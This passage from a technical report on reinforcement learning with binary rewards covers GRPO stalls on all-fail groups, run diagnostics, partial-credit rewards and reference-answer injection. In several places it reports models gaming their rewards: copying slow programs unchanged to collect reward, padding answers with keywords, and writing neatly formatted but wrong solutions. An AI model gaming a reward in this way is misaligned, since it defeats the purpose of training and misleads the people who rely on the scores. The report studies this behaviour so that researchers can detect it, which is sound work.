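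Testing the verifier first on the reference answers and then on correct rewordings of them shows whether it rejects right answers. If it rejects a correct rewording such as "minor left-sided pleural fluid without pneumothorax", the measured $p$ is too low. In one of Verma's evaluations, the trained model looked broken because it used up its 512 tokens on reasoning before stating an answer, and the parser took a number from the middle of the reasoning. With a longer limit, reasoning switched off and a strict parser, it scored 90.5%, against 89.5% for the untrained model.

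A verifier that is itself a language model needs the same check on a sample of real failures. Yan and colleagues' X-ray verifier was 94% accurate in groups where it failed every sentence, so 6% of the sentences it rejected there were acceptable. If the errors were independent, about 27% of these all-fail groups of five would have contained at least one acceptable sentence.

Reading the failed outputs reveals format problems. The model may have the right finding but add a paragraph of advice, or it may continue the prompt instead of answering it. Putting a worked example in the prompt, or scoring the outputs with a more lenient parser, tests for such problems by showing whether $p$ rises sharply. These details can matter a lot. In Nie and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, the untrained model scored about 25% in one set-up and 81% in another.

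The remaining failures probably reflect a lack of ability, though that too has degrees. For each of 98 hard mathematics problems, Lu and colleagues had a stronger model write a simpler, related problem with its solution, and checked that this example did not give away the original solution. With the example in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. The model could evidently carry out most of the steps but did not find them without help.

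A problem's difficulty also depends on the model attempting it. With the problems and the token limit unchanged, switching to a different model moved 32.3% of the problems between the classes "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved". A pass count from one model is therefore a poor guide to how difficult another model will find the same problems.

### Signs during a run

Once training starts, the most useful number is the share of all-fail groups. Verma logs it with the share of all-pass groups, the mean reward and the spread of rewards. The two shares need separate lines because a high all-fail share calls for easier prompts, while a high all-pass share calls for harder ones. In Lu and colleagues' full collection of about 78,000 mathematics problems, 88% gave gpt-oss-120b no signal at a 32K-token limit, mostly because they were too easy. All eight attempts succeeded on about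 82% of the collection and failed on 6.3%.

The total can also rise when training is going well. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to operate phone apps, first with SFT and then with GRPO. During GRPO, the share of rollouts with an advantage within 0.01 of zero rose from 0.14 to 0.48. They attribute this to the policy becoming more predictable, which produces both all-pass and all-fail groups, rather than to binary rewards themselves. These shares also depend on group size, so they are comparable only between runs that use the same $G$.

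If the reward has several parts, each should be plotted separately. Verma describes a case in which the score for correct formatting climbed to its maximum while accuracy stayed near zero, so the total reward rose as if the model were learning the task.

The gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, falls to zero in an all-fail batch unless a KL penalty keeps it above zero. The loss is less useful for detecting the problem because the advantages in a group cancel out, so the GRPO loss is close to zero at the first update on each batch even in a healthy run.

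Without a KL penalty, the policy stays essentially the same through a series of all-fail batches, so their rollouts count as one large sample, and waiting longer only adds to it. At 1,024 rollouts per step, ten steps without a pass put an upper bound of about 0.03% on the average $p$. Verma recommends deciding before launch how many initial steps to allow with no reward and no mixed groups before stopping the run and changing the task.

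A rule based on the share of empty steps would be too strict. Verma nearly stopped a healthy run of a 32-billion-parameter model because 70% of its steps had zero reward. The model was learning steadily from the other steps, which contained mixed groups.

### Sudden first successes

Some prompts produce no successes for many steps and then appear to become solvable all at once. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 mathematics problems for ten steps. They recorded how long each prompt took to produce its first success and checked whether anything in the earlier failures predicted it.

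Part of the suddenness comes from the measurement. A success rate that rises slowly from 0.1% to 2% appears as a jump from "unsolved" to "solved" at the step where the first pass occurs, and the prompt may well look unsolved again at the next step. In one set of replays from a shared checkpoint, with 64 rollouts per prompt, an average of 120 prompts went from unsolved to solved and 116 went the other way. An unchanged policy would produce equal numbers in both directions. The net gain was 4 prompts, compared with 15 in a second set of replays, which Zhu and colleagues class as the worse of the two and which did score lower on three separate test sets.

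Failed attempts differed in *entropy*, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy in the first fifth of the text was higher on prompts that the model later solved than on prompts that stayed unsolved, where the model settled on one approach sooner. The signal is weak for any single prompt. In a test on programming problems, a similar measure ranked a later-solved prompt above a still-unsolved one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

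Zhu and colleagues also used the signal in a training method, Negative-Augmented Policy Optimization (NAPO). When every attempt in a group fails, NAPO penalizes all but the lowest-scoring one, and it penalizes those with the most early entropy most heavily. With 256 attempts per problem, NAPO solved 80% of AIME 2024 against GRPO's 70%, and 53% of AIME 2025 against 47%. Each test has 30 problems, so NAPO solved three more problems on the first and two more on the second. Results on a Llama model were mixed.

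A control run gave every failure in an all-fail group the same advantage of −0.1. Judging by its gap to NAPO's score, it solved about 10% of AIME 2024 at the first attempt, close to the untrained model's 8.6% and far below GRPO's 28%. In the previous section's disagreement over whether to penalize failures at all, this result supports the MaxRL team's choice to leave all-fail groups alone, and it is a reason for caution about the fixed ±1 rule.

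### All-fail groups and test scores

Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of GRPO at a series of checkpoints and divided each version's test score by the better of the two scores at that checkpoint. This relative score had a correlation of −0.86 with the share of all-fail prompts. The version with more all-fail prompts at a given checkpoint therefore tended to have the lower test score, but the correlation does not measure a link with final performance across many runs.

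This makes the all-fail share a reasonable warning sign but does not show that all-fail groups caused the lower scores, because a weaker model fails more training and test problems alike. Successive checkpoints of one run also resemble each other, so the reported significance (p < 0.001) probably overstates the evidence.

Changing the share on purpose is a better test of cause. Lu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on 6,922 problems with the original mix of difficulties, and separately on only the 862 that had given mixed results. Training on the smaller set led to better test scores. But most of the removed problems were too easy, so the experiment is better evidence about groups without signal in general than about all-fail groups. Zhang and colleagues' method uses extra rollouts on all-fail prompts and raised the proportion of prompts with a success by 26%. Final accuracy improved only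 slightly, but the method also cut training compute by almost half, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### Other failures called collapse

Many papers call a stall a collapse, and they use the same word for at least three other problems that need different remedies.

| Failure | Reward over time | Entropy | Success with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Near zero from the start | Stays near its starting value | Hardly changes |
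| Loss of diversity after success | Rises, then levels off | Usually falls | Can drop below the untrained model's |
| Entropy collapse | Can freeze at any level | Falls sharply | Stops growing with more attempts |
| Divergence | Often rises, then crashes | Can fall or shoot up | Drops |

Loss of diversity is in a sense the opposite of a stall, because it happens when some outputs already earn reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces it to the binary reward itself. A policy that always writes the same passing sentence earns the same average reward, 1, as a policy that spreads its probability over all passing sentences, so the reward does not favor the more varied policy.

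In theory, the KL penalty breaks the tie. As the coefficient $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy approaches the untrained model restricted to its passing outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. A real network usually cannot represent that distribution exactly, so it has to trade variety against the pass rate. Dymetman gives a toy example with five outputs, three of them valid. One candidate policy passes 93% of the time and keeps nearly the right mix of valid outputs. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Calculating the training objective for both shows that the narrower policy scores higher whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064. The $\beta$ values quoted earlier in this report, from 0.04 to 0.001, are all smaller, although a five-output example is weak evidence of the exact threshold for a language model.

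The sign to look for is a success rate that rises when the model gets one attempt at each problem but falls when it gets many. In Zhu and colleagues' results on Math-Beyond, a set of especially hard problems, GRPO raised the single-attempt rate from 4.3% to 13.4% but lowered the 256-attempt rate from 39.8% to 33.7%. Both rates rose on AIME 2025, so the loss doesn't always occur.

In entropy collapse, the model becomes nearly certain of each next token, so its rollouts look almost alike, whether they are right or wrong. Verma reports a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. If the repeated answer is wrong, the groups become all-fail and the dashboard resembles a stall, but the entropy log distinguishes the two. In a true stall, the weights have barely moved, and the model's outputs are as varied as they were at the start.

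Divergence comes from updates that are too large or otherwise badly set. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen 3 8B on MATH with a constant learning rate. The reward rose until about step 200, then crashed to nearly zero by step 280. Gradually lowering the learning rate after a short warm-up prevented the crash.

Bad settings can also produce what looks like a stall. Kazakov and Javat mostly used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices whose size depends on a number called the rank. On DeepMath-Hard, a collection of 5,399 very difficult problems, Qwen 3 8B reached 73.1% at rank 64 but only 4.7% at rank 128. Both runs used the same untrained model, problems and verifier, so a low starting success rate cannot explain the gap. With larger batches, and so fewer updates, accuracy at rank 64 also stayed near the floor throughout, while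 a rank-8 run climbed slowly to 20.3% before running out of steps. Kazakov and Javat note that an earlier study by Thinking Machines Lab used the same base model at rank 128 without any collapse, so the limit is specific to their recipe and not to LoRA in general. If the test before training found a reasonable $p$ but the run stays flat, the optimiser is worth checking before changing the reward.

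### Cold starts that succeed

The claim that binary rewards always fail from a cold start is false. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is one counterexample, and there are others.

| Model and test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 77.9% | DeepSeek-R1 report |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 8.6% | 28.3% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 200 competition problems | 47.5% | 68.6% | Zhu and Han |
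| Qwen 3 8B, DeepMath-Hard | not reported | 79.3% | Kazakov and Javat |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DeepMath-Hard | not reported | 2.7% | Kazakov and Javat |
| Apertus 8B, DeepMath-Hard | not reported | 2.3% | Kazakov and Javat |

The first three models could already solve a fair share of the problems. At a success rate of 15.6%, about 74% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success if all the problems were equally hard. Reinforcement learning therefore had successes to learn from in the first batch, unlike in the GRPO runs on captions and X-ray reports, described in a later section, that stayed flat.

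The last three rows are harder to interpret. Kazakov and Javat trained all three models without SFT under one recipe, and the scores are the best they obtained with LoRA. They hypothesize that the scores differ because Qwen was pre-trained on about 36 trillion tokens and the other two on about 15 trillion each, but the models also differ in architecture and training data.

A lower starting success rate would explain the result more simply, but *Structure Over Scale* reports no scores for the untrained models. Llama's 2.7% could be where it started. Some of Qwen's LoRA runs scored very low throughout, so it may have started low too. If so, whether training succeeds could depend on a few percent of outputs passing at the start. Sampling 64 answers per problem from each untrained model would largely settle the question.

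The comparison is also uneven because Kazakov and Javat tried the full range of LoRA ranks only on Qwen, so the other models had fewer chances to do well. Their reward was also not strictly binary, since it added up to 0.75 for correct formatting to the 1 for a correct answer. A group of entirely wrong answers can therefore still produce an update, but it teaches formatting, not mathematics. On MATH, which is much easier than DeepMath-Hard, Llama averaged 30.2% over three runs with the same kind of training. Llama could evidently earn rewards on easier problems, but without a starting score it is unclear how much of the 30.2% came from training.

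## Making the reward less strict or the tasks easier

Some verifiers are strict only because they apply a cut-off to a score. The X-ray verifier in *S-GRPO*, for example, computed a similarity score and gave a reward of 0 to every sentence that scored below 0.9, however close it came. When such a score exists, the easiest remedy is to train on it directly.

### Cutting a graded score at a threshold

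Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, measured what a cut-off costs. Their model had to draw a box around an object in an ImageNet photograph. The graded reward was the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, meaning the area they share divided by the total area they cover. One version trained on the overlap itself. Two others received 1 if the overlap exceeded a cut-off (0.5 or 0.75) and 0 otherwise. The approximate results on new images were:

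| Reward in training | Boxes with overlap above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap itself | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| 1 if overlap exceeds 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| 1 if overlap exceeds 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |

Each binary version did as well as the graded one up to its own cut-off but worse above it, because a barely acceptable box and a nearly perfect one both received a reward of 1. More rollouts didn't eliminate the difference.

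None of these runs stalled, so the experiment shows the harm a cut-off does when successes are available, but doesn't show how to recover from a cold start. It does suggest starting with a lenient cut-off and then tightening it. The model trained at 0.5 ended up passing the 0.75 test 30% of the time, which would give a second, stricter stage plenty of successes.

The binary versions used MaxRL, the method from the earlier section that maximises the logarithm of the success rate. The graded version used its generalisation, TailRL. If $p(\tau)$ is the probability that a rollout's reward exceeds $\tau$, TailRL maximises

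$$\int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\, d\tau$$

With a 1/0 reward, $p(\tau)$ is the success rate at every threshold, so the integral is $\log p$. In practice, TailRL splits one unit of credit at each threshold among the rollouts that exceed it. Suppose four boxes have overlaps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. All four share the credit up to 0.1, two share it from 0.1 to 0.2, and the best box gets all of it from 0.2 to 0.7. Their weights are 0.025, 0.025, 0.075 and 0.575, so the best box gets 82% of the total, compared with 64% if the weights were proportional to reward.

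This matters because a graded reward alone may not be enough. In a second experiment, a small model had to find the shortest path through a text maze. Failed paths earned partial credit for ending closer to the goal. After varying amounts of supervised pretraining, the model's initial rate of finding a shortest path ranged from 0.83% down to 0.012%. At the low end, GRPO didn't learn reliably despite the partial credit, whereas TailRL did. (A later section describes another partial-credit benchmark on which GRPO barely moved.)

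In a third experiment, a model trained with GRPO learned to copy its input instead of improving it. The task was to rewrite slow programs, and the model earned the speedup if the new program was correct, or 0 if it wasn't, so copying the input unchanged reliably earned 1. At first, 2.1% of rewrites were both correct and faster. After GRPO training, more than 98% of the programs were correct, so the correctness figures would not have revealed the problem, but the best of 1,024 attempts averaged 0.98 times the original speed. With TailRL, the best of 1,024 averaged 7.7 times the original speed.

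### Partial credit from a judge

When every sample in a group fails, partial credit still produces an update as long as at least two scores differ. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a tiny difference can count as much as a large one. If seven X-ray sentences score 0.30 and one scores 0.31, the best one gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single success among seven failures. If the extra 0.01 is noise in the grader, training reinforces that sentence as strongly as it would a real success. A judge that is accurate about pass and fail may still be unreliable at ranking failures.

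The simplest way to give partial credit is to use the verifier's uncertainty. Su and colleagues had a language model judge answers as 1 or 0, then compared two rewards, the verdict itself and the probability the model gave to 1. The probability did better in all six combinations of training algorithm and verifier, by 1.5 to 5.3 percentage points on questions across many college subjects. The model already answered 15% correctly before training, so these runs had some correct answers to reward from the start.

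This kind of reward measures the verifier's confidence more than the answer's partial correctness. A wrong answer earns 0.4 if it is vague enough that the verifier gives it a 40% chance of being right. Su and colleagues also scored the test answers with the same 72-billion-parameter model that served as one verifier and trained the other, so some of the gain may come from fitting that model's judgments.

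A rubric makes partial credit explicit by scoring separate criteria. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers drew four criteria from these explanations: keeping the question's intent (35% of the rubric score), keeping names and numbers (25%), being specific (25%) and being a clean single line (15%). A language model scored each criterion from 0 to 2, and the total reward combined the rubric score with a graded measure of whether the search found the answer.

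| Reward | Groups of eight with any signal, before training | Answer in top three results, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Binary: answer found or not | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search result | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search result plus rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |
| No rewriting at all | – | 71.9% |

The graded search reward gave the model over six times as many groups with a training signal as the binary one, but the trained model did no better than leaving the question unchanged. The binary result is also weaker evidence about cold starts than it seems, because only about 18% of groups were all-fail under the binary reward. Most of the groups without a signal were presumably all-pass.

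The rubric can reward a model for doing very little. A word-for-word copy of a clear question could get full marks for intent, names and tidiness, which make up 75% of the rubric score, even if the search then found nothing. When the rubric made up 45% of the reward, the copy would earn about 0.34 out of 1. To check for gaming, Bansal and colleagues had two language models judge the final answers without access to the rubric. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges rated answers from training with the rubric about 0.01 higher than answers from training with the graded search reward alone. The gain is small, but it appeared with both judges and at every rubric weight tried.

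Other tasks have no such criteria, but failed attempts can still be compared. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, did this with agents that fix software bugs. Given the correct fix, the policy compared pairs of its failed attempts and chose the one in each pair that had made more progress. The resulting ranking gave each failure a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15, so no failure could outscore a pass. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bugs in open-source projects, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 33.2%, compared with 31.0% when trained with the verifier alone. Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9%, so the ranking was informative. A 32-billion-parameter model gained 1.1 points, which is within the variation between repeated tests.

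An agent could earn these bonuses without fixing anything, for instance by opening relevant files and running tests. The trained model did run tests after editing slightly more often (31.1% against 30.1%), but such a small change is little evidence of gaming. The limit of 0.15 keeps the bonuses small relative to a pass in mixed groups, but not in all-fail groups under GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation scales them back up to full strength.

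### Scoring the steps

A process reward model is a neural network that scores each step of a solution. It can give credit for a good beginning even when the final answer is wrong, but its scores can be wrong. Agrawal and colleagues therefore designed VeriGate to use this model only when the verifier fails every attempt in a group. When some attempts in the group pass and others fail, VeriGate works the same way as ordinary GRPO.

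In an all-fail group, each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. VeriGate subtracts the group's average credit and divides by the standard deviation, which gives different advantages to different parts of one attempt. The following averages cover six mathematics tests for a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| Verifier only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
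| Step scores multiplied into one reward, no verifier | 10.0% |
| The same combined reward, used only in all-fail groups | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit in every group, no verifier | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting the step scores to all-fail groups mattered more than how the scores were used in the update. With step scores in every group, the combined reward performed very badly, but it did better than plain GRPO when the verifier alone scored the mixed groups. VeriGate's 3.0-point gain over GRPO is less impressive than it looks, because about 2.1 points of it come from a single test, AMC. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain was 1.6 points.

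The evidence of gaming is clear for the combined reward. The model trained on it averaged 0.51 on the process reward model used in training but 0.03 on an independent one, and its average verifier reward was only 0.017. One of its solutions followed a neat step-by-step format but made a basic reasoning error. VeriGate's scores on the two process reward models were much closer, at 0.20 and 0.14.

VeriGate can still reward a solution for having more steps instead of better ones. If every step scores between 0 and 1, adding steps can only increase the credit for the start of a solution. Four mediocre steps at 0.5 give the first one a credit of 2.0, while two good steps at 0.9 give it 1.8. Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate is unaffected by any shift or rescaling that applies equally to the whole group, but extra steps in one attempt don't affect the group equally. On a set of especially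 hard prompts, the steps looked better with VeriGate, but the verifier's reward stayed close to zero, as it did with GRPO.

### Overlap with a reference text

A caption or report has no reasoning steps to score, but it often has a reference text. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, built a reward called RLVRR from such texts. A language model first lists the key points of the reference, then picks out short keywords for each. For each key point, the content reward is

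$$\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of } K_z \text{ and } K_y}{\max(\text{length of } K_z,\ \text{length of } K_y)}$$

where $K_z$ is the sequence of keywords as they occur in the reference and $K_y$ is the sequence of those same keywords as they occur in the rollout. A common subsequence keeps the order but may skip items. The content reward averages this fraction over the key points. A second reward comes from small programs that check length, formatting and other features of style, and the total is the average of the two.

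The X-ray sentence could be scored as one key point with the keywords "small", "left", "effusion" and "no pneumothorax". "Small right pleural effusion, no pneumothorax" matches three of the four and gets 0.75, the intended partial credit, where a strict verifier would give 0. But "Small left effusion has resolved, no pneumothorax" gets 1 because it contains every keyword in order, although it reports that the fluid has gone. "Small left or right effusion, no pneumothorax" also gets 1, because "right" isn't a keyword and adding it doesn't lower the score.

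When Jiang and colleagues replaced the formula with the percentage of keywords that appear anywhere in the answer, the model gamed this simpler reward by writing very long answers that included as many keywords as possible. Its average score over five tests of open-ended writing and instruction-following fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it reached with no content reward. In the full formula, repeating a keyword lengthens $K_y$ and lowers the score, and the style checks discourage padding with other words.

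The full reward worked well from a cold start. Qwen2.5-3B, with no prior fine-tuning, rose from 9.6 to 31.1 after GRPO on 10,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning reached 26.7 with the same prompts and 30.5 with ten times as many. A reward based on BLEU, an older measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, reached only 23.8, so results depend on what the reward matches. Jiang and colleagues did not test a strict binary reward, so it is unclear whether training with one would have stalled. Their tests also measure general helpfulness, and a missing keyword is less likely to ruin a helpful answer than "left" in place of "right" is to ruin a medical report.

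### Four methods that stayed at zero

Graded rewards need some source of information about failed attempts. Methods that try to extract it from the final 1/0 rewards run into trouble when those are all 0. Prakash and Buvanesh showed this on the task described earlier, finding the path to a given tip of a star-shaped graph. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, using four methods:

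- Dr. GRPO, which is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.
- VinePPO, the method from the earlier section that values each step by sampling completions.
- Progress Rewards, which does the same but has a different model, the prover, write the completions.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, also mentioned earlier, which aims for at least one success in N attempts.

All four stayed at zero. VinePPO and Progress Rewards are meant to give denser feedback, but they can't assign any credit when no completion succeeds.

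To fix this, Prakash and Buvanesh tried two stronger provers, which could already solve the large graphs about 65% and 85% of the time. With these provers, 50 to 60% of the steps received non-zero credit, but the policy still never solved the task, and its outputs often broke down into repeated characters. They suspect that the provers were too different from the policy, since a step that helps a capable solver may not help a model that can't continue from it. This is probably the most useful negative result in the study, because learning failed even though the gradient was no longer zero.

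All four methods learned the easier control task, which had three branches of three nodes and which the model could sometimes solve before training, so faulty implementations probably don't explain the zeros.

### When easier tasks help

Adding easier graphs to the training data did work, with plain Dr. GRPO and the same 1/0 reward. The size of the easier graphs was critical.

| Training graphs, in equal shares | Success on graphs with ten branches of ten |
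|---|---|
| Ten branches of ten only | None |
| With two branches of five | None |
| With five branches of two | None |
| With five branches of five | About 85% |
| With all three easier sizes | Learned |
| Five branches of five only | About 65% |

The last row comes from the weaker prover, which reached 65% on large graphs without training on any. The model therefore learned most of what it needed from the medium-sized task, and the rest from the large graphs once it could sometimes solve them.

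In both failed mixtures, the model learned a strategy suited only to the easy graphs. When those graphs had only two branches, it learned to check two branches and then answer. When their branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the tip in the list of connections and never needed to backtrack. In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5, the reward for solving every easy graph and no hard one.

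The explanation for the two-branch mixture is probably incomplete. A model that checked two of ten branches at random, and followed them without error, would find the right one a fifth of the time, which would give GRPO plenty to learn from. The model must also have made errors in following the longer branches. Training on graphs with branches of length five could have taught it to avoid those errors, but evidently did not.

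Easier tasks therefore seem to transfer when the model can already solve some of them and the simplest way to solve them is also part of the solution to the hard task. This is hard to know in advance. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available difficulty, since the mixture of all sizes worked even though it contained both unhelpful sizes. Their evidence comes from one small model on a task where hard examples are just bigger versions of easy ones.

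Training on easier problems seems to help less in mathematics. In the run by Zhu and Han described earlier, the training data included over 1,800 problems that the model could already solve at least occasionally, yet most of the problems it had never solved stayed unsolved. A hard problem may depend on an idea that no easier problem requires, so the model won't learn it by practising on easier ones.

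For the X-ray sentence, an easier task might be to state only whether there is fluid and on which side. Learning to read this from the image would help the model write the full sentence. But if most training images showed fluid on the left, the model could do well by always answering "left", much as the graph model did by checking two branches. To prevent this, the easy examples would need a balance of findings.

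### Larger groups and discarded groups

Without any change to the reward or the tasks, one can simply sample more. A group contains at least one success with 95% probability when

$$G = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

At a success rate of 10% this takes 29 rollouts per prompt, and at 0.1% it takes 2,995. An alternative is to keep groups of eight, discard those in which every reward is the same, and sample new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, does this under the name dynamic sampling. For a batch of 128 prompts that all have the same success rate, the average cost per training step is:

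| Success rate $p$ | Rollouts for a 95% chance of success on each prompt | Rollouts to fill the batch with mixed groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,712 | 1,798 |
| 1% | 38,272 | 13,255 |
| 0.1% | 383,360 | 128,449 |
| 0.01% | 3,834,368 | 1,280,448 |

An ordinary step with groups of eight uses 1,024 rollouts. At a success rate of 0.1%, a step needs about 374 times as many rollouts with larger groups and about 125 times as many with refilling. Neither method finds more successes per rollout, since 1,000 rollouts at that rate contain one success on average, whether they form 125 groups of eight or a single group.

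Discarding all-fail groups without replacing them saves compute because the trainer skips the backward pass for rollouts that would have contributed nothing, although it has already generated them. Removing prompts that fail repeatedly saves the generation too. But the verifier's gradient on a discarded prompt remains zero, so the model learns nothing about that prompt from its removal. The batch shifts toward prompts the model can already solve some of the time. Training on those may help the model solve the hard ones, but this can't be detected on prompts that are permanently removed, which is a reason to retest discarded prompts now and then.

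In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 24.6% on the six mathematics tests with DAPO and 24.8% with plain GRPO. DAPO gave no visible gain, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering because DAPO also changes the clipping limits.

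## Injecting the reference answer among the model's attempts

Discarding an all-fail group saves compute, but the model learns nothing from that prompt. If the dataset has a reference answer for the prompt, the trainer can add it to the group as though the model had written it and give it a reward of 1. The group then contains a success, so the advantages are no longer zero. This method, called injection, needs only the reference answers that supervised fine-tuning would use, without partial credit or easier tasks.

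The idea is older than GRPO. In *Neural Symbolic Machines* (2017), Liang, Berant and colleagues trained a model to answer questions by writing small programs that query a database. Correct programs were hard to find, so they kept the best one found so far for each question and gave it a fixed share of the weight in the REINFORCE update. That program came from the model's own search, whereas most newer methods inject an answer from a person or a stronger model.

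### The algorithm and its advantages

S-GRPO, the method of Yan and colleagues, handles each prompt in six steps:

1. Sample $G$ outputs from the current policy.
2. Score each one with the binary verifier.
3. If at least one passes, make an ordinary GRPO update and go to the next prompt.
4. If all fail, discard the output with the lowest probability under the policy and put the reference answer in its place, with reward 1.
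5. Recompute the mean, the standard deviation and the advantages for the new group.
6. Update the policy with the usual clipped objective and KL penalty.

The advantages in step 5 depend only on the group size. One reward is 1 and the other $G-1$ are 0, so the mean is $1/G$ and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)} = \frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G}$$

Dividing each reward's distance from the mean by this number gives

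$$A_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1-1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = \frac{0-1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}}$$

With $G = 5$, the size Yan and colleagues used, the reference gets +2 and each failure gets −0.5:

| Output | Source | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax. | Reference | 1 | +2 |
| Small right pleural effusion, no pneumothorax. | Policy | 0 | −0.5 |
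| Large left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax. | Policy | 0 | −0.5 |
| No acute abnormality. | Policy | 0 | −0.5 |
| Frontal chest X-ray of an adult. | Policy | 0 | −0.5 |

A genuine lone success in a group of five would get the same +2. (Software that divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when it computes the variance gives 1.79 and −0.45, still a ratio of four to one.)

Discarding the least likely output in step 4 keeps the failures that the policy is most likely to repeat. But the probability of a whole text falls with its length, so unless the trainer corrects for length, this rule usually discards the longest output. Two of the methods below replace the first failure in the group, which amounts to a random choice.

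### What the first update does

At the first update on a batch, every ratio $\rho_i$ is 1 and clipping has no effect. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient for an injected group is

$$\frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i=1}^{G-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\right]$$

where $y^*$ is the reference and the $y_i$ are the remaining failures. The first term in the brackets is the SFT gradient for the reference answer. The second pushes the policy away from the failures. For a group of five, the factor in front is 0.4. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Contrastive Policy Optimization*, derive nearly the same expression for their method, GCPO. They divide each log-probability by the length of the output, so a reference of several thousand tokens does not outweigh a short one.

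When successes are rare, the second term contributes very little on average because the score functions of the failures nearly cancel out, as an earlier section showed. The expected update is therefore almost entirely 0.4 times the SFT gradient. In a single group, however, the second term can be large. The average score function of four unrelated failures is about half as long as the score function of one, and the term pushes the model away from whatever it happened to write.

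Injecting the reference answer gives a biased estimate of the policy gradient, which is the success rate $p$ times the average score function over the policy's own successes. Injection uses one success from elsewhere and leaves out the factor $p$. Omitting $p$ makes the method useful, because that factor causes the plateau. An unbiased estimator would have to multiply the reference's term by an importance weight, which is the reference's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the source that supplied it. If a dataset always supplies the same 40-token sentence, the source probability is 1. If the policy gives each token a probability of 0.5, the weight is $0.5^{40}$, or about one in a trillion, and the reference would have practically no effect.

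Wu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their update is not an unbiased policy gradient. Yan and colleagues treat SFT as a special case of GRPO with a single output, the reference, whose advantage equals its raw reward. This requires changing the advantage formula, because GRPO's own formula gives a group of one an advantage of 0. Injection is more accurately described as a switch between two kinds of training, with GRPO on prompts the model can sometimes solve and something close to SFT on the rest. On those unsolved prompts, it therefore shares a weakness of SFT, which is that it directly raises the probability of only one wording even though the verifier might accept hundreds.

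### Clipping and unlikely words

Clipping starts to matter at the second update on a batch. For an injected answer, the trainer computes the ratio's denominator by running the reference text through the old policy and recording each token's probability. With the usual limit of 1.2, a reference token stops receiving gradient once its probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.0012, or from 0.5 to 0.6. A token that starts at 0.9 never reaches the limit, because its probability would have to be 1.08.

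Clipping is therefore tightest on the words the model most needs to learn. In the X-ray example, these might be "effusion" and "pneumothorax", if the untrained model tends to write a general description of the picture. If each visit to the prompt raised a token's probability just to the limit, going from 0.001 to 0.5 would take 35 visits, which means 35 passes through the data. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a symmetric limit restricts unlikely tokens most, and that DAPO raises the upper limit to give them more room. At DAPO's common setting of 1.28, the same rise would still take 26 visits.

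Real training should be faster than this. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains that clipping removes the incentive to go past the limit but does not strictly bound the change in the weights, so a single large step can overshoot. The model can also learn the word "effusion" from other X-rays. Still, unlikely tokens are more likely to be clipped because their ratios vary more. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives how this spread grows as a token's probability falls.

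S-GRPO's formula is stricter still, because it uses one ratio for the whole output. A 40-token reference reaches a ratio of 1.2 when each token has become 0.46% more likely, and then the entire sentence stops contributing to the gradient. If the formula is implemented literally, the model would have to learn most of what it can from an injected sentence in the first update on each batch.

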